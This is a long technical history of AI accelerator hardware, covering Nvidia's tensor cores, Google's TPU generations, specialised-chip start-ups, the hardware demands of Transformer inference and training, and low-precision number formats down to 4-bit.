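Nvidia's more lasting answer was to put matrix units inside its GPUs. Nvidia's white paper on the V100, the first chip of the Volta generation, describes 640 of these units, called tensor cores (Nvidia, 2017). In each clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together, the cores reach a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. A tensor core uses each number in only four multiplications, compared with 256 in the TPU's grid, so the GPU has to fetch numbers from its registers more often. But small matrices are less likely to leave part of a tensor core unused.

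Nvidia advertised a twelvefold rise in peak speed over the P100, its previous data-centre GPU. Much of this came from changes other than the tensor cores. The V100 was a third larger and had more ordinary cores, which made it 1.5 times as fast on 32-bit numbers. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit inputs doubled that speed, so the ordinary cores could reach 31 trillion FLOP/s. The tensor cores multiplied this by four. Both chips had the same 300-watt limit, so four is a fair estimate of the specialisation gain at peak speed.

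Real programs gained less. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tensor cores reached 83 trillion FLOP/s on large matrices, two-thirds of their peak and about three times the speed of the ordinary cores on 16-bit numbers. A simple program that multiplied many small matrices reached only 4 trillion. Memory bandwidth had risen by less than a quarter since the P100, from 732 to 900 billion bytes per second, so programs with low arithmetic intensity also gained little.

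AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* described the tensor core as less flexible than an ordinary core, but still programmable. Most researchers never had to program it, because Nvidia added support to the libraries that deep-learning software already used for matrix multiplication. Existing programs therefore needed few changes.

Nvidia also redesigned the rest of the chip. Its vice president Bryan Catanzaro called Volta "a completely different processor" from its predecessor (AIwire, 2017). The V100 was still a GPU, with 5,120 ordinary cores, 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and graphics circuits, but most of its speed on neural networks came from units that did the same job as the TPU's grid. After 2017, one could no longer infer much about how a chip multiplied matrices from whether it counted as a GPU or a dedicated AI chip.

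### TPUs for training

Meanwhile, Google was making its TPUs more flexible. It began work on the second version in 2014, this time for training, which is harder to build for. The chip has to store each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, and these can take up ten times as much memory as the weights. Small weight adjustments would be lost to rounding in 8-bit integers, so the new chip multiplied in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range. Because training one of Google's production networks would have taken a single chip two to 16 months, hundreds of chips had to work together.

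| | TPU v1 | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service from | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Peak, trillions of operations per second | 92 (8-bit) | 46 (16-bit) | 123 (16-bit) | 275 (16-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, billions of bytes per second | 34 | about 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 2,700 | 66 | 137 | 229 |
| Most chips in one system | – | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

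Version 2 used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, to solve the first TPU's memory problem. The engineers also replaced the large grid of 256 by 256 multipliers with smaller grids of 128 by 128. In simulations of convolutional networks, four small grids were busy 37 to 48% of the time, compared with 22 to 30% for one large grid with the same number of multipliers. The large grid was busy less often because many matrices were too small to fill its 256 rows.

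In 2015, while the team was designing version 2, other researchers published batch normalisation, a way of rescaling numbers between layers that made training up to 14 times faster. It relied on operations that a matrix grid cannot do, so the team had to enlarge the chip's vector unit, which handles everything except matrix multiplication, and add a circuit for inverse square roots. If the method had appeared a year or two later, the chip was specialised enough that it might have been out of date by the time it was ready.

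Google built network links into each chip and wired the chips into a pod, a grid whose opposite edges connect so that every chip has neighbours on all sides. After each training step, the chips use these links to combine their weight adjustments. Version 3 doubled the number of matrix units and added liquid cooling. On 1,024 of these chips, three of six production networks ran at 99% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, and a fourth ran at 96%. Embeddings, the large lookup tables that turn words or products into lists of numbers, limited the other two, both MLPs, to 14% and 40%.

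*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, which connects blocks of 64 chips through switches made of tiny movable mirrors. The mirrors redirect beams of light, so operators can route around broken machines or change the network's shape to suit a job. In one test, a better arrangement of 512 chips trained a language model 2.3 times as fast as a novice's arrangement. In another, the improved arrangement was 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. The switches and their optical parts made up less than 5% of the system's cost.

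TPU v4 also had an improved version of a separate unit for embeddings, which Google's workload needed in addition to matrix units. The unit took up about 5% of the chip. Moving the embedding tables to CPU memory made a recommendation network five to seven times slower.

Google's TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3. Jouppi and colleagues attribute about 40% of that gain to better manufacturing and the rest to design. With the matrix grid already in place, increases in peak speed again depended on Moore's law. The increase in v4 came almost entirely from smaller transistors, which made room for twice as many multipliers.

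Google's advantage over GPUs was much smaller by then. On five standard training tests in 2019, TPU v3 and the V100 were about equally fast, but the V100 used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power. TPU v4 trained BERT 1.15 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, which drew 1.93 times as much power. On ResNet, an image-recognition network, TPU v4 was 1.67 times as fast and the A100 drew 1.33 times as much power. Multiplying the speed and power ratios gives TPU v4 about 2.2 times the A100's work per watt on both networks, whereas the first TPU had 14 to 29 times the K80's. The early figures are for inference and the later ones for training, and Google produced both comparisons. But much of the drop is probably real, because Nvidia had adopted the TPU's main idea.

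### Hennessy and Patterson's case for specialised chips

John Hennessy and David Patterson made the general argument for such chips in their June 2018 Turing Award lecture. They called the chips domain-specific architectures, meaning programmable processors designed for one class of problems. Both had ties to Google. Patterson joined the company in 2016, after the first TPU was in service, and helped write the paper that evaluated it. Hennessy chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet.

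The argument begins with the end of easy gains from manufacturing. By 2018, chips had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's law predicted, and Dennard scaling had ended.

Hennessy and Patterson also argued that CPU designers could no longer make up the difference by running more instructions at once. A modern core may have 60 instructions in progress, including about 15 branches whose outcomes it has to guess. To waste only 10% of its work, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time (0.993^15 ≈ 0.9). On a set of standard programs, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions.

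More cores do not solve the problem either, because most programs contain steps that have to run one after another. If those steps take up 1% of the running time, 64 cores make the program at most 39 times as fast, while using up to 64 times the power.

The remaining option was specialisation, which Hennessy and Patterson expected to help for four reasons. One instruction can control many operations. Software can plan memory use in advance, which saves the energy that caches would use. The chip can use numbers with fewer bits when the task allows it. And programmers write in specialised languages such as Google's TensorFlow, which describe whole matrix operations, so the compiler can more easily find what can run in parallel.

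The premises about CPUs are well supported, and the TPU's results fit the conclusion. But the argument only supports the claim that specialised chips will beat CPUs. It is not a reason to prefer the TPU to the GPU, because Hennessy and Patterson counted GPUs as domain-specific too. They declined to predict which of the many new designs would win and expected the market to decide.

### The start-ups

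Dozens of start-ups were already betting that a chip designed for neural networks from the beginning would beat a converted graphics chip. Five of them show how varied the designs were.

| Company | Design | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nervana | No ordinary caches; software controlled all data movement | Intel bought it in 2016 and ended its chip line in 2020 |
| Habana | Eight programmable cores, HBM and built-in Ethernet links | Intel bought it in 2019 and kept developing its Gaudi chips |
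| Graphcore | 1,472 small cores and 900 megabytes of on-chip memory | SoftBank bought it in 2024 |
| Cerebras | A single processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory | Later found customers for fast text generation |
| Groq | A chip whose compiler planned every step in advance, with all weights in on-chip memory | Later found customers for fast text generation |

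None of them displaced Nvidia. Reuther and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Habana's later chips had "gained some good traction", but Intel missed its 2024 target of $500 million in Gaudi sales.

A shortage of memory explains part of Graphcore's difficulties. Its second chip had no external memory attached, so its cores could reach all their data very quickly but had little room to store it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. Stored as 16-bit numbers, these would fill the on-chip memory of nearly 400 Graphcore chips, or the HBM of five A100s. The design also did poorly on smaller networks. A system of 256 TPU v4 chips trained BERT 4.3 times as fast as 256 Graphcore chips, and ResNet 4.5 times as fast, even though TPU v4's peak speed was only 1.1 times as high. Jouppi and colleagues cite this as evidence that peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to real performance. But a shortage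 of memory cannot be the whole explanation, since Habana used HBM, as Nvidia did, and also failed to win much of the market.

Software probably mattered more. The same V100 was 1.9 times as fast as TPU v2 on standard tests for which Nvidia had tuned the programs. It was only 0.4 times as fast on Google's production networks, mainly because nobody at Google had adapted them to 16-bit arithmetic on GPUs. Tuning made nearly a fivefold difference, more than most start-ups could hope to gain from better hardware. In six months, new software alone made TPUs 2.1 times as fast on the standard tests and GPUs 1.3 times as fast.

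Nvidia understood this advantage and, in a 2017 statement published as FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, promised to tune every major deep-learning framework for Volta. It also released the design of an inference unit for free, saying "No one else needs to invest in building an inferencing TPU". A start-up had to write a compiler and libraries for each framework before a customer could try its chip. Google had to do the same work for the TPU, but it controlled both the chip and the programs, and by 2022 it did over 90% of its training on TPUs.

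The start-ups were also unlucky with their timing. Graphcore, Cerebras, Groq and Habana all began in 2015 or 2016, when no GPU had matrix units, and by the time their chips were ready Nvidia was selling tensor cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate a threefold lead lasts less than two and a half years, about as long as it takes to develop a chip. The neural chips of the 1990s had lost to CPUs in the same way. A tenfold lead would have lasted almost five years, but after 2017 no chip had that large a lead over GPUs in training.

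The networks were changing too. At a leading chip-design conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks, which made up 5% of Google's inference work that year. The Transformer did not yet exist, but by October 2022 Transformers accounted for 57% of training on TPU v4. Google's chips could run them because most of their computation was still matrix multiplication, and the vector units could be programmed to do the rest.

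## Fitting hardware to the Transformer, 2017 to 2024

Google's TPUs could run Transformers without changes partly because the Transformer's designers had parallel chips in mind. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a network for translation. The best translation systems of the time were mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. After each token, a recurrent network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the sentence so far. It cannot process the next token until that update is finished. A Transformer has no hidden state and compares every token directly with every other, so it can process all of them at once.

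### One layer as a list of operations

Each token enters a Transformer layer as a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this list by each of three weight matrices to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token B is to token A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The result for A is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the network can learn to give "cat" a large weight when processing "it".

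If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query, the whole calculation is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own weights, and combines the results with another weight matrix. A feed-forward network of two plain layers of neurons then processes each token separately.

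*The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (Anthony, Hatef and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of every matrix product in a Transformer layer. The table applies its formulas to a 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 reading 2,048 tokens. The model represents each token with 2,560 numbers and has 32 attention heads, each using queries of 80 numbers.

| Step | Matrix product | Large? | Share of operations |
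|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | None | – | Under 1% |
| Queries, keys and values | (2,048 × 2,560) × (2,560 × 7,680) | Yes | 22% |
| Attention scores | 32 of (2,048 × 80) × (80 × 2,048) | Many narrow ones | 6% |
| Softmax | None | – | Under 1% |
| Averaging the values | 32 of (2,048 × 2,048) × (2,048 × 80) | Many narrow ones | 6% |
| Combining the heads | (2,048 × 2,560) × (2,560 × 2,560) | Yes | 7% |
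| Normalisation | None | – | Under 1% |
| Feed-forward, first layer | (2,048 × 2,560) × (2,560 × 10,240) | Yes | 29% |
| Feed-forward, second layer | (2,048 × 10,240) × (10,240 × 2,560) | Yes | 29% |

Large multiplications by weight matrices make up 88% of the work. The work of computing the attention scores and the averaging grows with the square of the text's length, and in this model it would equal all the other work at about 15,000 tokens.

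Ivanov and colleagues found with BERT that the steps without a matrix product take a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. Their share of the time shrinks as models grow. Anthony and colleagues found that matrix products took 68% of the time in a medium-sized model and 95% in a large one.

### Why the design suited parallel chips

Vaswani and colleagues objected to recurrence mainly because it "precludes parallelization within training examples". A recurrent layer needs n sequential steps for n tokens, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer multiplies a single row by its weights 1,000 times, but a Transformer multiplies 1,000 rows at once. In the example layer from the first section, this raised the number of operations per byte from 1 to 333. A recurrent network can process several texts at once, but memory limits how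 many.

The designers also chose to score tokens by multiplying queries by keys, which could be done with highly optimised matrix code. This made the method much faster in practice than additive attention, an existing method that used a small neural network to compare each query with each key. In theory, the two needed about the same amount of arithmetic.

The smaller of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs and translated English into German better than any earlier system. The P100 had no tensor cores, Nvidia's units for matrix multiplication, so the Transformer already suited parallel chips without them.

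Attention also needed little computation at first because sentences are short. It takes less arithmetic than a recurrent layer only if the number of tokens in the text is smaller than the count of numbers used to represent each token, which was 512 in the smaller model. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, uses 8,192, but texts can now run to more than 100,000 tokens. Some researchers have therefore returned to recurrent designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports competitive performance from a recurrent design whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

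### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

A trained Transformer can read a prompt in parallel (prefill) but has to write its answer one token at a time (decode), because each new token is part of the input for the next.

In a language model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The chip stores them in the key-value cache and at each step computes a query, key and value only for the newest token. This takes far less arithmetic than reprocessing the entire text at every step, but the chip has to read the whole cache for each token it generates.

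*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) measured the effect on a TPU v2. Reading a token took 1.7 microseconds and writing one took 46, even with 1,024 texts in the batch. Training took only 13 microseconds per pair of input and output tokens, even though it includes the backward pass.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, or parameters, stored in 8 bits each. They take up 70 billion bytes (70 GB) and fit into the H100's 80 GB of memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second this takes 20.9 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations. The H100's peak for 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds and the arithmetic units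 are idle more than 99% of the time.

If B users share the chip, it still reads the weights only once per step, but it does B times as much arithmetic. For a model with P weights of w bytes each, on a chip with a peak of C FLOP/s and a bandwidth of M bytes per second, the two times are

reading the weights: Pw / M
arithmetic: 2PB / C

They are equal when B = wC / 2M. For the H100 this gives 1,979 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295 users. P cancels out, so the number is the same for a model of any size. It is also the same for 16-bit weights and arithmetic, because w doubles and C halves.

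| Users | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 2.3 ms | 1,500 | 11% |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 14,100 | 100% |

These figures leave out the cache, which users cannot share unless their texts begin in the same way. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

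where the 2 stands for keys and values. For Llama 3 70B in 16-bit numbers, this comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes. The 10 GB left over on the H100 would hold about 30,000 tokens, roughly 100 for each of 295 users.

Adding chips provides the missing memory, but decode still isn't compute-bound for long texts. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the arithmetic intensity of Llama 3 70B with a 128,000-token text, whose cache takes up 42 GB. Decoding for one user performs 2.6 operations per byte. Serving more users at once raises this to at most 11.3, because each user adds another cache to read. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed.

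Prefill therefore needs hardware with fast arithmetic, while decode needs hardware with fast memory. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), large data centres now commonly run the two on separate groups of accelerators, and some companies have begun to build separate chips for them.

### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia's H100 (2022) was the company's first GPU with a feature named after the Transformer. The table compares it with the A100 (2020).

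| | A100 | H100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on 16-bit numbers, trillions of FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 3.2 times |
| Peak on the smallest floating-point format, trillions of FLOP/s | 312 (16-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 6.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth, trillions of bytes per second | 1.6 | 3.35 | 2.2 times |
| Memory | 40 GB | 80 GB | 2 times |
| Links to other GPUs, billions of bytes per second | 600 | 900 | 1.5 times |
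| Power limit | 400 watts | 700 watts | 1.75 times |

The matrix units had been growing since the V100, whose tensor cores each did 64 multiplications per clock cycle. The rated speeds imply 256 for the A100 and 512 for the H100. The H100 also has a circuit that copies whole blocks of a matrix into on-chip memory, which previously required many of the GPU's threads to calculate addresses.

Memory and the links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one chip. Stored in 16-bit numbers, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s. If each chip holds half of every weight matrix, the two can read their halves at the same time and generate tokens up to twice as fast, but they have to exchange results in every layer. Nvidia sold a version of the H100 with 188 GB of memory, which it advertised for language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

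The Transformer Engine combines software and tensor-core circuitry to choose between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers for each layer. It also rescales the numbers to fit the narrow range of 8 bits. In the Nvidia blog post *H100 Transformer Engine Supercharges AI Training*, Salvator says that this doubles the speed of matrix products without loss of accuracy.

Very little of the H100 is specific to Transformers. Nvidia (2022) divides the sixfold rise in peak speed into 1.2 times from more groups of cores, 2 times from faster tensor cores, 1.3 times from a higher clock speed and 2 times from the 8-bit format with the Transformer Engine. The first three multiply to 3.2 and help any network that consists mostly of matrix products. The tensor cores can also multiply 8-bit matrices from other networks that tolerate the lower precision. Only the rules for choosing the format depend on the type of network.

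Nvidia also designed the H100 for work other than Transformers. It tripled the speed of 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and added instructions for comparing DNA sequences. It reduced graphics support, leaving only two of the chip's 66 processing clusters able to draw images. On the five-step scale, the H100 remains a programmable accelerator.

Nvidia advertised much larger gains than sixfold, including up to 30 times the A100's inference speed on a language model with 530 billion parameters. But at the one-second response limit in that comparison, Nvidia projected that the A100 system would handle 4 requests at a time and the H100 system 60, so much of the gain came from larger batches. Anthony and colleagues report that H100 systems were about three times as fast as A100 systems on standard BERT tests, which is close to the gain in 16-bit speed. Decoding for a single user could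 speed up by at most 2.2 times, the increase in memory bandwidth, unless the weights also used fewer bits.

### What model designers changed

Researchers often gained more by changing the model or its software to suit the chip. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that computes the same attention formula in a different order. The usual program wrote the full table of scores to external memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the weights out and read them again to average the values. For the GPT-3 layer above, the table takes up about 270 million bytes, while an A100 has roughly 20 million bytes of the on-chip memory that FlashAttention uses, which is about ten times as fast as external memory.

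FlashAttention splits the table into blocks that fit on the chip. Softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which isn't available until the program has processed every block, so the program keeps a running total and corrects the weighted average as it goes. Suppose e to the power of the first two scores is 1 and 3, and the matching values are 10 and 20. The total is 4 and the average is 17.5. In the next block, the exponentials are 4 and 2, and the values are 30 and 40. The new average is (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 30 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 27, exactly what a calculation over the whole row would give. The program can discard the first block's scores once it has that block's total and average.

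In training, FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores for the backward pass instead of storing them. On an A100, this raised the arithmetic for one model's attention by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with standard software. FlashAttention helps less in decode, where the chip still has to read the whole cache.

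Programmers have to rework FlashAttention for each generation of chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that its block sizes depend on the chip's on-chip memory and that the third version's 8-bit speed-up does not work on the A100. Nvidia's more recent Blackwell GPUs compute matrix products so fast that softmax is now the bottleneck, according to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026). A circuit for softmax would be more specific to Transformers than anything in the H100, though chips built only for Transformers go much further.

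To make decoding faster, designers had to shrink the cache. Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, let all the heads share one set of keys and values. In a translation model with eight heads, this cut the time per decoding step from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds and left training speed almost unchanged. Translation quality fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5 on the standard BLEU scale.

In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. They converted Google's T5-XXL model by averaging the keys and values within each group, then training it for another 5% of the original number of steps.

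| Version of T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One set for all heads | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Using eight groups made the model 5.4 times as fast on the same TPUs, a bigger gain than a new generation of memory usually brings. Ainslie and colleagues caution that the summarization scores, which make up most of the average, are a flawed measure of quality. Llama 3 70B uses the same method, dividing its 64 heads into eight groups. Without grouping, its cache for 128,000 tokens would take up 336 GB instead of 42 GB.

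Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic instead. They replace the feed-forward network with several networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. Each token therefore needs only a quarter of the experts' arithmetic, but all eight have to be in memory.

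For a single user, the chip also reads only a quarter of the experts' weights. This advantage disappears in a batch because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a given expert goes unused only about 1% of the time with 16 users, so the chip reads nearly all the weights. Each expert receives only a quarter of the batch, so the experts need about 1,180 users instead of 295 to become compute-bound. Such models suit operators with many users, plenty of memory and fast links between chips, since the experts are often on different chips. Salvator reports that H100s cut the training time of one such model, with 395 billion parameters, from seven days to 20 hours. The rise in peak arithmetic explains only part of this speedup, and faster links probably account for much of the rest.

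The simplest adaptation is to choose layer sizes that suit the matrix units. An A100's tensor cores work best on 16-bit matrices when every dimension is a multiple of 64. The GPT-3 model in the table has queries of 80 numbers, which is not a multiple of 64, and at least four other groups of models copied its shape. Changing from 32 heads to 20 makes the queries 128 numbers long. Anthony and colleagues found that this made the model 1.18 times as fast, though having fewer heads may reduce accuracy. The programmer Andrej Karpathy sped up a small GPT model by about 25% by enlarging its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 50,304, the next multiple of 64.

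The best matrix sizes also depend on the number of processors, which varies from machine to machine. An A100 has 108 groups of cores, and each computes one block of the result at a time. A matrix product that divides into 109 blocks takes almost twice as long as one with 108, because the last block needs a second round. The Summit supercomputer has six GPUs per server, while most data centres have eight, so designers who trained models on Summit had to choose between sizes that split well six ways and sizes that would run well for everyone else.

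## Fewer bits per number, from 64-bit to 4-bit arithmetic

Using 8-bit numbers accounted for a factor of two in the H100's sixfold gain in peak speed. With fewer bits per number, a chip needs less energy, area and memory traffic for each operation, but it rounds numbers more coarsely. Designers had made this trade several times before. Scientific programs traditionally use 64 bits per number and graphics programs 32, while Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (2024) can multiply 4-bit numbers.

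### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after a leading 1:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant subtracted from the stored exponent to allow negative powers of 2. The 4-bit format E2M1 has two exponent bits, one mantissa bit and a bias of 1. Its largest number has the exponent bits 11, which is 3 in binary, and the mantissa bit 1, which gives 1.1 in binary, or 1.5. The number is therefore 1.5 × 2^(3 − 1) = 6. More exponent bits extend a format's range, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers.

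| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 1.0000000000000002 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.0000001 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

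BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off. Nvidia's TF32 combines the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. Long multiplication pairs every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other, and each pair needs its own small circuit. Including the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 pairs, FP16 needs 121, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and FP4 4. A multiplier's area and energy therefore grow roughly with the square of the mantissa length. In Mark Horowitz's 45-nanometre energy figures, listed in the first section, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.4 times as much energy as a 16-bit one. This is less than the 4.8-fold difference in pairs because the circuits for exponents and rounding shrink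 more slowly.

A whole chip gains less from shorter numbers than its multipliers do. Halving the bits only halves the data moved between memory, registers and arithmetic units, and tensor cores add up the products in 32 bits however short the inputs are. The H100 multiplies TF32 matrices only half as fast as FP16 matrices, even though the two formats have mantissas of the same length, because each TF32 number occupies 32 bits in the registers and so doubles the data to be moved.

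Each halving of the bits roughly doubles the peak speed. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) report in *Quartet* that going from 8 to 4 bits on Nvidia's B200 almost doubles the speed and uses about half the energy. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chip runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, but Nvidia gave up other capabilities. Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra's speed on 8-bit integers (INT8) at 160 trillion operations per second, compared with 4,500 trillion for the B200.

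Epoch AI also found that, on average across many chips, matrix units are about 6 times as fast with TF32 as ordinary cores are with FP32, 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with INT8. These averages combine the gains from fewer bits and from matrix units. The speeds of individual chips, in trillions of operations per second, can be used to separate the two.

| | V100 | H100 |
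|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 16 | 67 |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 31 | 134 |
| FP16, matrix units | 125 | 989 |
| INT8, matrix units | – | 1,979 |

The V100 column shows the doubling from fewer bits and the fourfold gain from tensor cores described earlier. The H100 is 30 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, and going from 32 bits to 8 accounts for only a factor of four. (Epoch AI's text gives 59 times, which matches an Nvidia rating that assumes half the weights are zero.) Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists data compression, fewer buffers and faster memory access as further causes. The averages also depend on which chips support each format.

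### Scaling numbers to fit

Training uses three kinds of numbers: weights, activations (the outputs of each layer) and gradients, which determine how far to adjust each weight. Many gradients are tiny. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10^−8, so a gradient of 2 × 10^−8 rounds to zero and its weight isn't updated. Loss scaling prevents this. Before the backward pass, the program multiplies the loss (the measure of the network's error) by a factor such as 1,024, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. The gradient of 2 × 10^−8 becomes 2 × 10^−5, which FP16 can represent. The program then divides the gradients by 1,024 before it adjusts the weights.

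Rounding can also erase small weight updates. In FP16 the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, even if the program does it a thousand times. Mixed-precision training therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, where small updates accumulate, and makes a 16-bit copy for the matrix products. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it usually doesn't need loss scaling, but it still needs the master copy.

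In FP8, one scaling factor for the whole network is no longer enough, because some matrices contain much larger numbers than others. Per-tensor scaling gives each matrix its own factor, the format's largest number divided by the matrix's largest absolute value. The largest number in E4M3 is 448, so a matrix whose largest absolute value is 0.02 gets a factor of 448 / 0.02 = 22,400.

FP4 needs even finer scaling. The largest E4M3 number is about 230,000 times the smallest positive one, but in FP4 the ratio is only 12. Block scaling therefore gives each short run of numbers its own scale. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale in E4M3, and the whole matrix has another scale in FP32. Including the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

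Suppose a block contains the six weights below. The largest is 0.9, and dividing it by 6, the largest FP4 number, gives an ideal scale of 0.15. MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and the next one up is 0.25. NVFP4 can get close to 0.15, and the table uses exactly 0.15. Dividing a weight of 0.29 by this scale gives 1.93, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by 0.15 again gives 0.30.

| Weight | FP4 without a scale | Scale of 0.25 | Scale of 0.15 |
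|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| −0.46 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| −0.13 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.15 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Sum of errors | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Without a scale, half the weights round to zero. But block scaling is still vulnerable to outliers. If the first weight were 9 instead of 0.9, the ideal scale would be 1.5 and every weight below 0.375 would round to zero. Small blocks limit this error to the other 15 weights in a block in NVFP4 and the other 31 in MXFP4.

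### Training in 8 and 4 bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2024 that FP8 training works for a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. It used a separate scaling factor for each block of 128 by 128 weights and each run of 128 activations. In its tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16 training. FP8 training has since become common.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) took the next step with a model of 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The model was a hybrid that mixes Transformer layers with Mamba layers, a recurrent design. The training method had four parts besides the format itself:

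- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stayed in BF16. So did attention and the embeddings, or they used FP32.
- A Hadamard transform spread outliers over their neighbours. In its simplest form it replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 9 and 1 become 7.1 and 5.7. Applying it to both inputs of a matrix product leaves the result unchanged, apart from rounding.
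- Stochastic rounding removed bias from the gradients. It rounds 2.2 to 2 with a probability of 80% and to 3 with a probability of 20%, so the average is still 2.2.
- Weights shared scales in blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded weights.

Nvidia compared the result with the same model trained in FP8.

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
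| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| Coding, average of two tests | 59.52 | 56.67 |

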